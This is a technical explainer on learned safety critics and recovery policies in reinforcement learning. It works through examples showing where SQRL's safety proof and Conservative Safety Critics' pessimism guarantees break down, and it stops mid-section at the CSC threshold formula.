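# Safety critics and recovery policies in reinforcement learning: what their guarantees assume and what happens when the critic is wrong

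## What safety critics and recovery policies do

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure. In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or an industrial plant controller learns by trial and error, and the critic is meant to keep those trials from doing damage. A method can use the estimate to reject a risky action before the agent carries it out, or to hand control to a second policy, called the recovery policy, that steers the agent away from danger. Safety Q-functions (SQRL), Conservative Safety Critics and Recovery RL, all from 2020, use such critics. The protection they give depends on the critic's accuracy, and a critic learned from data is at best approximately right.

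At each time step, the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and produces a numerical reward r. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much distant rewards count.

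Safe exploration adds a binary failure signal c, equal to 1 in states that count as unsafe (the robot has fallen, the hand has dropped the cube) and 0 everywhere else. A failure ends the episode. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011, first published in 2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, point out that if failure is folded into the reward as a large penalty, the designer does not know how likely failure remains. Their example is a chemical plant, where it seems wrong to put the yield and the damage from an explosion on one scale. They instead maximise the return while keeping the probability of reaching an error state below a limit. A problem with one quantity to maximise and a limit on another is called a constrained Markov decision process. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same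 formulation. The agent in that paper stores each step as (s, a, s′, r, c) in a replay buffer and trains on the stored steps repeatedly, so much of its training data can come from policies it no longer uses.

### The exact critic, worked by hand

The exact critic of a policy π, written Q, gives the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … when the agent starts in s, takes action a and follows π from then on. Since a failure ends the episode, at most one term of the sum differs from zero. With γ = 1 the sum is simply the probability of ever failing, which is the version that Geibel and Wysotzki defined; with γ below 1 it is a discounted probability, in which later failures weigh less. Separating the first step from the rest gives the recursion

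Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′,a′)]

where c is the signal in s, and a′ is the action that π takes in s′. In a failure state the value is 1. Anywhere else it is the average of the next step's values, multiplied by γ. Equations that tie the value at one step to the value at the next go by the name of Bellman equations. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, the paper behind SQRL, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, both train their critics on this one.

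Suppose a robot can be on the floor, on a ledge, or fallen. On the floor it can stay or climb, and climbing always brings it to the ledge. On the ledge it can climb down or lean out to grasp something. Climbing down returns it to the floor with probability 0.9 and leaning out with probability 0.5; otherwise it falls. A careful policy stays on the floor and would climb down from the ledge. With γ = 0.9, the recursion for staying gives Q = 0.9·Q, so Q = 0. For climbing down it gives Q = 0.9·(0.1·1 + 0.9·0) = 0.09. Climbing up leads to the ledge, where the careful policy climbs down, so Q for climbing up is 0.9·0.09 = 0.081.

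A bold policy always climbs and always leans out. After leaning out, the robot falls half the time, and the other half it is back on the floor and climbs again. If x is the value of leaning out, then x = 0.9·(0.5 + 0.5·0.9x), which gives x ≈ 0.756, and climbing has the value 0.9x ≈ 0.681. The dynamics and the action are the same as before, but the action's risk is more than eight times as high because a different policy follows it. The table adds a third policy, a busy one that always climbs and always climbs down.

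| Action | Careful policy | Busy policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: stay | 0 | 0.269 | 0.613 |
| Floor: climb | 0.081 | 0.299 | 0.681 |
| Ledge: climb down | 0.090 | 0.332 | 0.641 |
| Ledge: lean out | 0.450 | 0.585 | 0.756 |

An exact critic is thus exact for only one policy. Suppose a designer uses the careful policy's critic to reject every action with a value above 0.1. Climbing and climbing down both pass. The busy policy takes only these two actions, so it passes the check at every step, even though its own discounted risk is about 0.3 and it is certain to fall eventually. The check misses this because the critic's values are correct for the careful policy, which the robot is not following.

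Discounting shrinks the value of distant failures. At γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to come in fifty steps has a value of about 0.005, which is below almost any threshold. Setting γ to 1 would avoid this, but then the recursion for an action that leaves the agent in the same safe state becomes Q = Q, which every number satisfies. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) studied the same difficulty in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, for critics that take only the values 0 and 1 in deterministic systems. The undiscounted equation can have several solutions there too, including a useless one that marks every action as unsafe. They note that a discount restores a single solution but reduces accuracy, and that designers compensate with stricter thresholds, which restrict exploration further.

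Castellano and colleagues also distinguish between states from which the agent can avoid failure forever by choosing suitable actions and states from which failure is inevitable whatever it does, such as being in a car one metre from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The border between the two is the safety boundary. After the car crosses it, the failure signal is still 0 until the car hits the wall, so the critic has to predict the failure in advance.

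### Filtering actions and triggering recovery

Q̂ denotes a learned critic and Q the exact one. The task policy is the policy the agent trains to earn reward, and the risk threshold ε is the critic value above which a method intervenes.

In filtering, the simpler intervention, the agent executes the task policy's proposed action only if Q̂(s,a) is at most ε, and otherwise draws another. SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics both work this way, but the latter trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure. If no sampled action passes, the agent executes a fallback action, usually the one with the lowest estimated risk. In Recovery RL, when the proposed action's estimated risk exceeds ε, a recovery policy trained to reduce the estimated risk acts in place of the task policy. Unlike a filter, the recovery policy isn't limited to actions that the task policy proposes. However, its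 training relies on the same Q̂ that triggers it, so an error in the critic can affect both when the recovery policy takes over and what it does.

An error in the risk estimate causes a mistake when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold ε. If an action's true risk exceeds ε but the estimate does not, the method allows the action, which is a missed danger. A false alarm occurs when the estimate exceeds ε but the true risk does not. The method then blocks an acceptable action, and the agent loses reward or never explores the states that action would have led to.

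All three methods aim at safety during training, which is harder to achieve than safety of the finished policy. A guarantee about the finished policy allows any number of crashes during training, and engineers can test that policy in simulation before they use it. During training, each intermediate policy acts in the world, and each update changes the policy whose risk the critic is supposed to estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues observe that an agent with only a binary signal and no earlier data must fail a few times to learn what failure is, so zero failures is impossible. A designer can move those failures into a simulator or a set of recorded accidents, but the critic may be inaccurate when the agent meets states that the recordings do not contain.

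### Average error and largest error

With three states, one can store Q in a table and solve for every entry. A robot with joint angles, velocities and camera images has far too many states for that, so its designers use function approximation, in which a neural network takes s and a as input and returns an estimate Q̂(s,a). Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the two sides of the recursion agree as closely as possible on the stored records, usually by minimising the average squared difference. The network also returns values for states and actions that no record contains, but the training loss does not measure the accuracy of those values.

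A critic's average error can be small while its error at one state-action pair is large. For example, suppose a critic is exact on all but one of 10,000 equally frequent pairs, and on that one it estimates a risk of 0.05 when the true risk is 0.95. The root-mean-square error over the data is only 0.009, but the largest error is 0.9, and with ε = 0.1 the pair is a missed danger. A safety filter checks single actions, so ruling out such a case requires a bound on the largest error, or at least on the error at the pairs the agent will meet.

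Researchers in reinforcement learning theory have long known about this gap. The classical guarantees bound the loss in performance by the largest error anywhere, but Scherrer (2013), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, remarks that implementations with function approximation control only an average error weighted by some distribution. Later results use such an average instead of the largest error, but their bounds include a constant called the concentrability coefficient. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, describes this coefficient as the greatest mismatch between the distribution of the data and the states and actions that any policy would visit. In the example above, a new policy that takes the one bad action at every tenth step takes it a thousand times as often as it appears in the data,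 and the average absolute error rises from 0.00009 to 0.09. Scherrer notes that the coefficient may be infinite, for instance in deterministic systems. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a theory review from October 2025, still describes the same gap between the largest error, which the classical bound requires, and the much weaker weighted error that the analysis of training controls.

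A second gap, between the Bellman error and the error in the value, is easier to overlook. Training can't measure the distance between Q̂ and Q because Q is unknown, so it measures the Bellman error, the amount by which Q̂ fails to satisfy the recursion. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows how loosely the two errors are related for ordinary value functions. If the largest Bellman error is C, the largest error in the value lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ), and the same holds for averages over the states and actions that the policy itself visits. With γ = 0.99 and a Bellman error of 0.01, the error in the value can be anything from 0.005 to 1, the largest error possible for a probability.

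Missing data make matters worse. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the dataset lacks even one transition that the policy would make, a function can satisfy the recursion on every record and still be wrong. Suppose the robot's replay buffer contains climbs from the floor to the ledge but no action taken on the ledge. The critic can then assign any value v to the ledge and 0.9·v to climbing from the floor, and its training loss will be zero. With v = 0, it predicts no danger anywhere. In their 2022 experiments on standard benchmarks, networks trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had a lower Bellman error but a higher value error than networks trained by an iterative method. SQRL and Recovery RL compute their training targets with a separate, delayed copy of the network, as iterative methods do, so this problem is probably less severe for them. But a low training loss is still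 poor evidence that a safety critic is accurate, and the records most likely to be missing are those from dangerous places, which the agent is meant to avoid.

### Two forerunners

Both parts of the scheme are older than the name "safety critic". In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) studied how to explore the controls of industrial plants without breaking them. They called a transition fatal if its reward falls below a fixed level, and a state supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. To keep the plant out of supercritical states, they combined a safety function with a backup policy. The safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took an action and then switched to the backup policy, whereas a safety critic estimates the probability of failure. The backup policy, either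 an existing controller or one learned from data, leads the plant back to known, safe states.

Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simplified gas turbine with two state variables, fuel and humming. When fuel is above half, humming grows at each step, and the controller can lower fuel by only 0.05 at a time, so failure is already unavoidable in many states with a good current reward. Exploration stayed safe in both experiments. The second used a backup policy learned from only 324 recorded transitions, and it explored a smaller area because the weaker backup policy made the safety function reject actions too early. This is mild evidence, since the problem was small and deterministic and a quadratic fit was enough for the safety function. Hans and colleagues call safe exploration "essentially solved" once a safety function and a backup policy exist, but they list error estimation for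 the safety function among the unanswered questions.

Nine years later, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks and simulated robots. The agent learns a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that returns it to its starting position. Before each forward action, the agent checks the reset policy's value function, and if the value is too low, it aborts and the reset policy takes control. When the reward for a reset is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this value is, apart from discounting, the probability that the reset will succeed. The value function is then a safety critic that estimates the probability of success instead of failure. On a task in which an arm pushes a puck, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets, and for a running robot near a cliff it needed about a tenth as many.

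Eysenbach and colleagues recognized that the critic's values might be poor for states the agent had not seen before, so they trained an ensemble, with twenty networks in most experiments, each starting from different random parameters. They compared aborting when any network gave a low value, when the mean was low, and only when all the values were low. On the pushing task, a single network failed to learn and still required many manual resets. In the robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference. They took this as a sign that the ensemble helps by reducing bias in unfamiliar states and that a more cautious rule adds little. They ran only five random seeds for each setting, and the reported medians cover only the seeds that solved the task.

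Even with an ensemble, the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one, a limit stated at the end of Leave No Trace. Two methods from 2020 changed the scheme in different ways. Srinivasan and colleagues kept the prediction of failure but dropped the reset policy, which returns the agent to its starting state. Thananjeyan and colleagues kept a second policy but had it lead the agent to a nearby safe state, because a full return to the start can be impractical.

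## Safety Q-functions: rejecting risky actions, and a proof that assumes an exact critic

An SQRL agent has no reset policy to take over, so its only protection is to refuse actions that its critic rates too risky. It needs a working critic before it starts on a task where failures do serious harm, so Srinivasan and colleagues divide the learning into two phases. During pre-training, the agent practises an easier task where failures do little harm, for instance in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot, and learns both a task policy and a critic. During fine-tuning, it learns the target task while the critic filters its actions from the first step. The two tasks have different rewards and may have different physics, but the same signal marks failures in both.

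### From pre-training to fine-tuning

The filter works as a mask on the task policy π. It sets the probability of every action with an estimated risk above ε to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1:

π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q̂(s,a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

A critic estimates the risk of one particular policy, and Srinivasan and colleagues chose the masked policy π̄. The agent periodically runs a few complete episodes with the current mask, stores them in a small separate buffer, and updates the critic on those. A critic trained on all the agent's past data would rate even a careful step as dangerous, because the early policies acted randomly and often followed such steps with reckless actions. The task policy learns from a large buffer of all past steps, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards some randomness in the actions along with success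 at the task.

During pre-training, the agent samples actions until it finds one whose estimated risk is just below ε, then executes it. The outcomes show whether the critic correctly separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. The designers also tune ε and the critic's discount factor at this stage, because trying different values on the target task would be unsafe.

In fine-tuning, the agent draws several actions from the task policy at each step, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds ε, and picks among the rest, favouring those the task policy prefers. If none is left, it falls back on the action with the lowest estimated risk. Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but left it little chance of earning more reward in that episode. The task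 policy's training objective also includes the term ν(ε − Q̂), so that the policy learns to propose actions that won't be discarded. The algorithm adjusts the weight ν during training.

### The four assumptions and the proof

Srinivasan and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of every policy that the agent runs during fine-tuning. They make four assumptions for the analysis, "but *not* in our experiments":

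1. After pre-training, the critic is optimal: it gives the true expected failure probability for every state-action pair that the agent has experienced.
2. An action leads to a given failure state either with probability zero or with a probability above ε.
3. The pre-training data cover the states and actions that occur in fine-tuning.
4. In every safe state, some action has a positive probability of leading to another safe state.

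Here, a state counts as safe whenever its failure signal is 0, even if failure from that state is inevitable.

Lemma 1 states that any policy masked by the critic has a discounted failure probability of at most ε. Theorem 1 states that all new policies that arise in fine-tuning belong to the set of masked policies, and a corollary concludes that each of them meets the same bound. The mask enforces membership in the set by construction, so the guarantee depends on Lemma 1, which infers that a policy is unlikely to fail because every action passed the critic's check.

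The appendix gives an argument by contradiction for this step. Suppose a masked policy had a discounted failure probability of ε or more. Then at some point it takes an action that can lead directly into a failure state. By Assumption 2, that transition has a probability above ε, so the exact critic's value for the action should exceed ε too. By Assumption 1, the learned critic agrees with the exact one, and Assumption 3 extends this agreement to state-action pairs encountered in fine-tuning. The mask would then have removed the action, which contradicts the supposition. Assumption 4 is supposed to ensure that the mask always leaves at least one action available.

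If this argument worked, it would prove more than the theorem claims. A masked policy would never take an action that could lead directly to failure, so its failure probability would be zero, and ε would only separate no risk from some risk. That is unrealistic for a robot. In Srinivasan and colleagues' 2D task, for example, the agent's movements are noisy, so its chance of falling into a pit presumably rises gradually as it nears the edge. They also present ε as a way to choose how much risk the agent takes, which makes little sense if small risks don't exist.

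### Small risks that add up

Without Assumption 2, small risks can pass the mask one at a time and add up, as they did for the busy policy in the ledge example. Let γ = 1, so that the critic's values are plain probabilities. The pre-trained policy never fails. There is also an action with a 5% chance of immediate failure, after which, if all goes well, the pre-trained policy would carry on safely. The exact value of this action is 0.05, and with ε = 0.05 it passes. Fine-tuning now finds that the action earns reward, and the new policy takes it at every step. Each time the critic gives 0.05, the correct value for the old policy. Over 50 steps, the new policy fails with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. (The appendix uses a mask that also rejects values equal to ε, but a risk of 4.9% gives nearly the same result.)

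Restoring Assumption 2 rules out this case, but not all cases like it. Under an otherwise safe policy, an action with a one-step failure probability of p has a discounted value of γp, which can be below ε even when p is above it. Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1 as their default settings. An action that fails 12% of the time then satisfies Assumption 2, but its exact value is 0.084, so the mask allows it. For a policy that takes this action at every step, the discounted failure probability x satisfies x = 0.7·(0.12 + 0.88x), which gives x ≈ 0.22. This is more than twice the bound, even though all four assumptions hold as written. The undiscounted probability of failing within 50 steps is above 99%.

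Requiring failure transitions to have a probability above ε/γ closes this gap, but the assumption covers only the last transition, the one into the failure state, and not transitions into states where failure is likely. Suppose again that γ = 1 and ε = 0.05, and that an action carries the robot onto a patch of ice with probability 0.055. On the ice, whatever the robot does, it falls with probability 0.9 and otherwise slides back to solid ground. The only transition into failure has a probability of 0.9, far above ε, so the assumption holds. Under a policy that is otherwise safe, the action's value is 0.055 × 0.9 = 0.0495, which is below ε, so the critic accepts the action. A policy that uses it 50 times falls with a probability of about 92%, as before.

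The ice also shows that Assumption 4 doesn't guarantee an action that the mask will accept. Every action there has a 10% chance of reaching a safe state, so the assumption holds, but every action also fails with probability at least 0.9, so the mask rejects them all. The agent then executes its fallback action and falls nine times out of ten. The mask leaves a choice only if every state the agent reaches has an action whose value is below ε. Srinivasan and colleagues mention this condition only as a proviso after the proof in the appendix, and a positive chance of reaching a safe next state doesn't imply it.

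### Which policy the critic must be exact for

In all three counterexamples, the critic is exact for the pre-trained policy, but the robot runs a different one. If the critic were exact for the masked policy the robot runs, Lemma 1 would follow almost immediately, without Assumption 2. The policy's risk in its starting state is the average of Q over the actions it takes there, so if each of these values is at most ε, the risk is too. The proof of the corollary relies on such a critic, because it obtains each policy in fine-tuning by masking with a critic evaluated for that same masked policy.

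This definition is circular because the mask depends on the critic's values, which depend on the mask. Sometimes no policy satisfies it. The earlier action with a 12% failure probability is an example, at γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, if the agent's only alternative is a harmless action and the task policy picks the risky one nine times out of ten. If the mask blocks the risky action, the masked policy never fails, so the action's value is 0.084, which is below ε, and the mask should allow it. If the mask allows the action, the masked policy takes it often, so its value rises above 0.2, and the mask should block it.

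Srinivasan and colleagues' implementation happens to avoid this circularity, because it draws the next action in the critic's training targets from the unmasked task policy. They took this shortcut because the critic predicts failure for nearly every action early in training, and a mask based on it would reject most of the safe ones. An exact critic for the unmasked policy would be enough for a proof. Masking removes only the actions with the highest values, so it lowers the average risk in every state, and the masked policy is therefore no riskier than the unmasked one. An action with a value of at most ε under the unmasked policy is then at least as safe under the masked one. The published proof does not use this argument, which would still require an exact critic for the current task policy after every update.

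It is unclear how far the experiments met even the weaker requirement of updating the critic. The fine-tuning algorithm, as printed, takes the critic as an input and changes only the policy and the multipliers in its objective. But elsewhere Srinivasan and colleagues describe a safety layer that adapts in parallel with the policy, and an appendix reports a higher task reward when the critic is trained further than when it is not. If the critic stays frozen, it keeps estimating the old policy's risks, and the resulting errors can accumulate. Even if its values for the old policy are exact and every state has an acceptable action, the new policy's discounted risk can be as high as ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.33 at the default settings. Conservative Safety Critics scales its threshold by 1 − γ. If the critic keeps learning, it has to learn the new policy's risks from that policy's experience, including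 its failures, and until it has done so it is not the exact critic that the proof requires.

Changed dynamics cause a separate problem. Srinivasan and colleagues define the exact critic using the transition probabilities of the pre-training environment. That definition still fits if only the reward changes in fine-tuning. But one of their tests raises the friction under a walking robot's feet by 25%, so the same action in the same state can have a different outcome. A stride that trips the robot 1% of the time before the change might trip it 20% of the time afterwards, and a perfect critic from pre-training would still give the immediate risk as 0.007. Assumption 3 does not rule this out, because it only requires the old data to contain the stride.

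Assumption 3 is hard to satisfy even when the physics stays the same, because fine-tuning is meant to make the robot do something new, such as running faster or turning an object further, which takes it to states that were rare or absent in pre-training. Srinivasan and colleagues name queries outside the critic's training distribution as a subject for further work.

### What a discounted bound allows

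If an exact critic for the current policy is available at every step, the bound holds, but it limits the discounted failure probability, which can never exceed the true one, as Geibel and Wysotzki had already noted. Even at γ = 0.9, a certain failure 20 steps away has a value of only 0.12. At SQRL's default of 0.7, a certain failure only seven steps away has a value of 0.08, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the mask allows the action. The mask can therefore detect an unavoidable fall at most six steps ahead, in walking episodes that last up to 500 steps. If the fall becomes unavoidable earlier than that, the mask reacts too late to prevent it.

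*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009), a study of controlled random processes, interprets the discounted probability of reaching a set of states as the ordinary probability of reaching it before an independent clock stops. The clock has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step, so with γ = 0.7 it runs for a little more than two steps on average. SQRL's theorem limits the probability of failing before the clock stops. A policy with a constant 4.7% chance of failure per step has a discounted failure probability just below 0.1, which satisfies the bound. Over 100 steps, the length of an episode in SQRL's object-handling task, the same policy has a more than 99% chance of failing.

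A higher discount factor would make the bound more meaningful, but raising it too far makes the critic harder to use. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their trained critics for several navigation tasks and found that with a larger γ, the values rise more gradually toward an obstacle, which gives earlier warning. When they raised γ too far, high values spread over the whole space and the critic no longer distinguished safe states from unsafe ones. Geibel and Wysotzki suggested learning two estimates for each state, a discounted one to train the policy and an undiscounted one to test whether its risk is acceptable. SQRL uses a single discounted estimate for both purposes.

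### Experiments with SQRL

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in 2020 on three simulated problems. In the first, an agent that moves unsteadily on a plane has to reach a goal, either by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer way around them. In the second, a four-legged robot called Minitaur learns to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then has to run at 0.4 without falling. In the third, a five-fingered robotic hand with 24 joints learns to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and then has to rotate it by an eighth of a turn more without dropping it. They compared SQRL with plain SAC, trained in the same two phases without a safety critic, and with several earlier methods for safe learning, including Geibel and Wysotzki's.

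| Task (2020) | Failures during fine-tuning | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge between lava pits | SQRL fell about 1% of the time | All methods found good policies |
| Faster walking | SQRL fell about 5% of the time, SAC about three times as often | SQRL learned faster and more steadily than SAC |
| Cube rotation | SQRL dropped the cube least often | SAC scored higher but failed more often |

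On the cube, Srinivasan and colleagues found the masked policy sometimes too cautious, which suggests that false alarms kept it from actions it needed. They also varied the threshold in the lava task. Over several trials, the agent consistently went around the pits with ε = 0.05 and crossed the bridge between them with ε = 0.2. This is good evidence that the critic correctly rated the bridge riskier than the detour, but weaker evidence that 0.05 and 0.2 corresponded to real failure rates, since none of these experiments compares the estimates with how often the agent failed.

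The theorem does not explain why the robot falls only 5% of the time, because its bound permits nearly certain failure over a long episode. The likely explanation is that the critic learned to recognise when the robot was losing its balance, and that rejecting the worst actions in those moments was enough to prevent most falls. That is useful, but it depends on how well the critic transfers from one task to the next.

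Other groups have since examined the parts separately. Later in 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues used SQRL as a baseline for Recovery RL in simulated navigation and object handling, with the same pre-trained critic for both methods. The earlier methods they tested, including SQRL, tended to complete about as many tasks as Recovery RL but with many more failures. The comparison somewhat favours Recovery RL, because they chose the discount factor and threshold that suited it and then used the same values for SQRL. Their critic also started from recordings of deliberate collisions, whereas SQRL's pre-training lets the agent explore near the threshold. In a small control problem with a known solution, *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) found that SQRL's learning rule correctly identified most safe states, but only with a well-chosen threshold.

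*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) is the most direct test of Assumptions 1 and 3. It trained a critic with SQRL's objective for three robot tasks: pulling a block out of a stack, fitting a nut onto a peg, and plugging in a USB connector on a real robot arm. It then measured how well the critic distinguished dangerous trajectories, which ended in failure, from safe ones, first under familiar conditions and then after changes such as new camera angles, a shifted stack, or unfamiliar objects and cables near the socket. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous trajectories that the critic flags and the share of safe ones that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. After the changes, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.66 for the blocks and from 0.70 to 0.58 for the USB connector. On the nut task, the critic scored 0.52 even under familiar conditions. The share of dangerous trajectories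 that it missed rose from 23% to 39% for the blocks and from 42% to 49% for the connector.

Shithil and Liu also used this critic to filter a robot's actions while it learned. Unlike in SQRL as published, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations took over whenever the critic rejected an action. The robot still had fewer accidents than one with the same task learner and no filter: 220 against 270 with the blocks, and 35 against 56 in three-hour training sessions with the connector. When they replaced the critic with one that also estimates its own uncertainty, and let the recovery policy take over whenever that uncertainty was high, the counts dropped to 154 and 15. The same recovery policy could therefore have prevented many of the accidents that remained under the SQRL-style critic, but the agent trusted risk estimates based on too little data.

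## Conservative Safety Critics: training a critic to overestimate risk

When a critic has too little data to be accurate, its designer can still influence the direction of its errors. Conservative Safety Critics (CSC) trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, using a technique from work on learning from recorded data alone, and filters actions with the inflated estimates. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also drop SQRL's pre-training phase, so the agent starts on the target task with an untrained critic, though the designer can add any available recorded data to the replay buffer.

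### Conservative Q-learning with the sign reversed

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try actions itself. Its critic estimates future reward, and the training targets need values for the actions that the learned policy would take next. Some of those actions are not in the records, so the critic's values for them are guesses. Training moves the policy toward actions with high values, including actions whose values are too high, and the agent cannot discover these errors without new trials. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) makes the critic pessimistic by adding a term to the usual squared Bellman error. This term lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of the recorded actions.

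A failure signal works like a reward with the opposite sign, so reversing the sign of the added term turns a critic that underestimates reward into one that overestimates risk. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* describes CSC in the same way, as the standard recursion for failures plus conservative Q-learning with the sign reversed. The CSC critic minimises

α·( −E[Q̂(s,a_π)] + E[Q̂(s,a_D)] ) + ½·E[(Q̂(s,a_D) − y)²]

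Here s is a recorded state, a_D is the action recorded there, and a_π is an action the current policy would take in the same state. The target y is computed from the recursion using the critic's previous values. The term with a_π pushes up the estimated risk of the policy's current actions, and the term with a_D pushes down that of the recorded actions. The squared term pulls each recorded action's estimate toward its target, and the weight α determines how strongly the other two terms can pull it away.

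For a critic stored in a table, one can solve for the minimum by hand. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and β(a|s) the share of a among the actions recorded there. Setting the derivative to zero gives

new Q̂(s,a) = y + α·(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

The update pushes an action's estimated risk above its target if the policy takes the action more often than it appears in the recorded data, and below its target if the policy takes it less often.

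Suppose a robot arm can push a block slowly or fast. 80% of the recorded pushes are slow and 20% are fast, while the current policy chooses each half the time. The targets are 0.05 for a slow push and 0.30 for a fast one, and α is 0.1. The estimate for the fast push rises by 0.1·(0.5/0.2 − 1) = 0.15, to 0.45. The estimate for the slow push changes by 0.1·(0.5/0.8 − 1) = −0.0375, to 0.0125. The average estimated risk rises from 0.175 to about 0.231 over the policy's choices, but stays at 0.10 over the recorded actions.

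If the policy proposes an action that the agent has not recorded in that state, no squared error holds the critic's estimate down, and the update drives it up to the cap of 1 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues set. The critic then treats the action as certain failure. This improves on SQRL's objective, which does not constrain such estimates. The improvement does not extend to states with no recorded actions, such as the ledge in the earlier example, because the objective does not use them.

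### Conservative on average or at every action

Kumar and colleagues prove that their critic is pessimistic in a specific sense, and their theorem carries over to risk with the sign reversed. Let V(s) be the exact critic's average over the policy's actions in s, which is the policy's true discounted risk from there, and V̂(s) the learned critic's average. In the example, one update raised this average by α·D(s), where D(s) is the sum of (π − β)²/β over the actions. D(s) is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy and the records choose actions in the same proportions. After repeated updates, the theorem gives, with high probability,

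V̂(s) − V(s) ≥ E[ Σ γ^t·(α·D(s_t) − e(s_t)) ]

The sum runs over the states the policy visits starting from s. The term e allows for sampling error and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. The average is therefore an overestimate if α is large enough for α·D to exceed e in every state.

The theorem covers only states in the data and assumes that the data include every action for each of those states, which is impossible for a robot with continuous controls. The recorded outcomes must also be close to the true averages, a condition called concentration. The basic version assumes that the critic's values are stored in a table. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear functions and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis for deep networks to future work.

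The closer the policy is to the records, the larger α must be. Suppose the sampling error is 0.05. If the records are split 80 to 20 and the policy splits its choices evenly, D is 0.56, so any α above 0.09 is enough. If the records are split 55 to 45 instead, D is only 0.01 and α has to be about 5. If the policy's proportions match the records exactly, no α satisfies the condition.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on the critic's values, but it bounds only the average of those values under the policy. Their bound on the failure probability uses only this average. Kumar and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee deliberately, because a lower bound for every action would make the critic needlessly pessimistic. Improving a policy typically requires only the policy's overall value, but a safety filter compares individual actions.

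The average can be too high while the estimate for a dangerous action is too low. Suppose half the recorded pushes are fast, because the robot used to push fast more often, and the current policy pushes fast only 10% of the time. The episode ends after the push, so the targets are exact and do not depend on other estimates. Let α be 0.5, the value in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' experiments.

| Action | Share in records | Share in policy | True risk | CSC estimate | Estimate with every-action version |
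|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow push | 50% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Fast push | 50% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.063 | 0.383 | 0.883 |

The CSC critic overestimates the policy's risk sixfold, which is consistent with the theorem, but it rates the fast push as nearly harmless and the slow push as dangerous. More records would not correct this, since the targets are already exact. The error disappears only when the policy chooses fast pushes as often as they appear in the records. A mismatch arises naturally when an agent learns to avoid an action, because it then takes that action less often than it did in its old records.

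In longer tasks, overestimates in later states feed back into the targets and can offset the downward shift. Without sampling error, no action's estimate is more than α below its exact value. But an action that leads immediately to failure has no later states to raise its estimate, so the offset is smallest for the most urgent dangers.

The last column of the table uses an alternative from Kumar and colleagues, which omits the term for recorded actions. The shift is then α·π/β, which is never negative, so without sampling error every action's estimate is at least as high as its true risk. With a threshold of 0.1, this version would correctly reject the fast push, which the CSC critic would allow, but it would also reject the slow push, which is safe. The shift averages at least α per step, so with α = 0.5 about two steps are enough to add 1, the full range of a probability.

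In 2020, Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of this extra pessimism on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. The two versions they tested correspond to the last two columns of the table, except for the sign and how they choose which actions to push down. The version that is pessimistic on average underestimated the policy's return by 7 to 43 points, and the version that is pessimistic about every action underestimated it by 23 to 157 points.

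Researchers are still trying to reduce excess pessimism. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this by computing training targets over several recorded steps at once, and report clear gains over one-step methods on standard offline benchmarks. The resulting value estimates are closer to those of the policy that collected the data. When the critic estimates reward, this helps keep the new policy near familiar behaviour. In a safety critic, it could be a drawback, because the estimates would partly describe the risks of the old policy instead of the one the agent runs.

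### The exploration loop

In each epoch, the CSC agent runs episodes with the current policy and the filter, adds the steps to the replay buffer, and then updates the policy and the critic. The policy update increases expected reward while using a penalty with an automatically adjusted weight to keep the estimated failure probability below a limit χ. The update also restricts how far the new policy can move from the old one.

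The filter's threshold changes from epoch to epoch:

ε = (1 − γ)·(χ − F)

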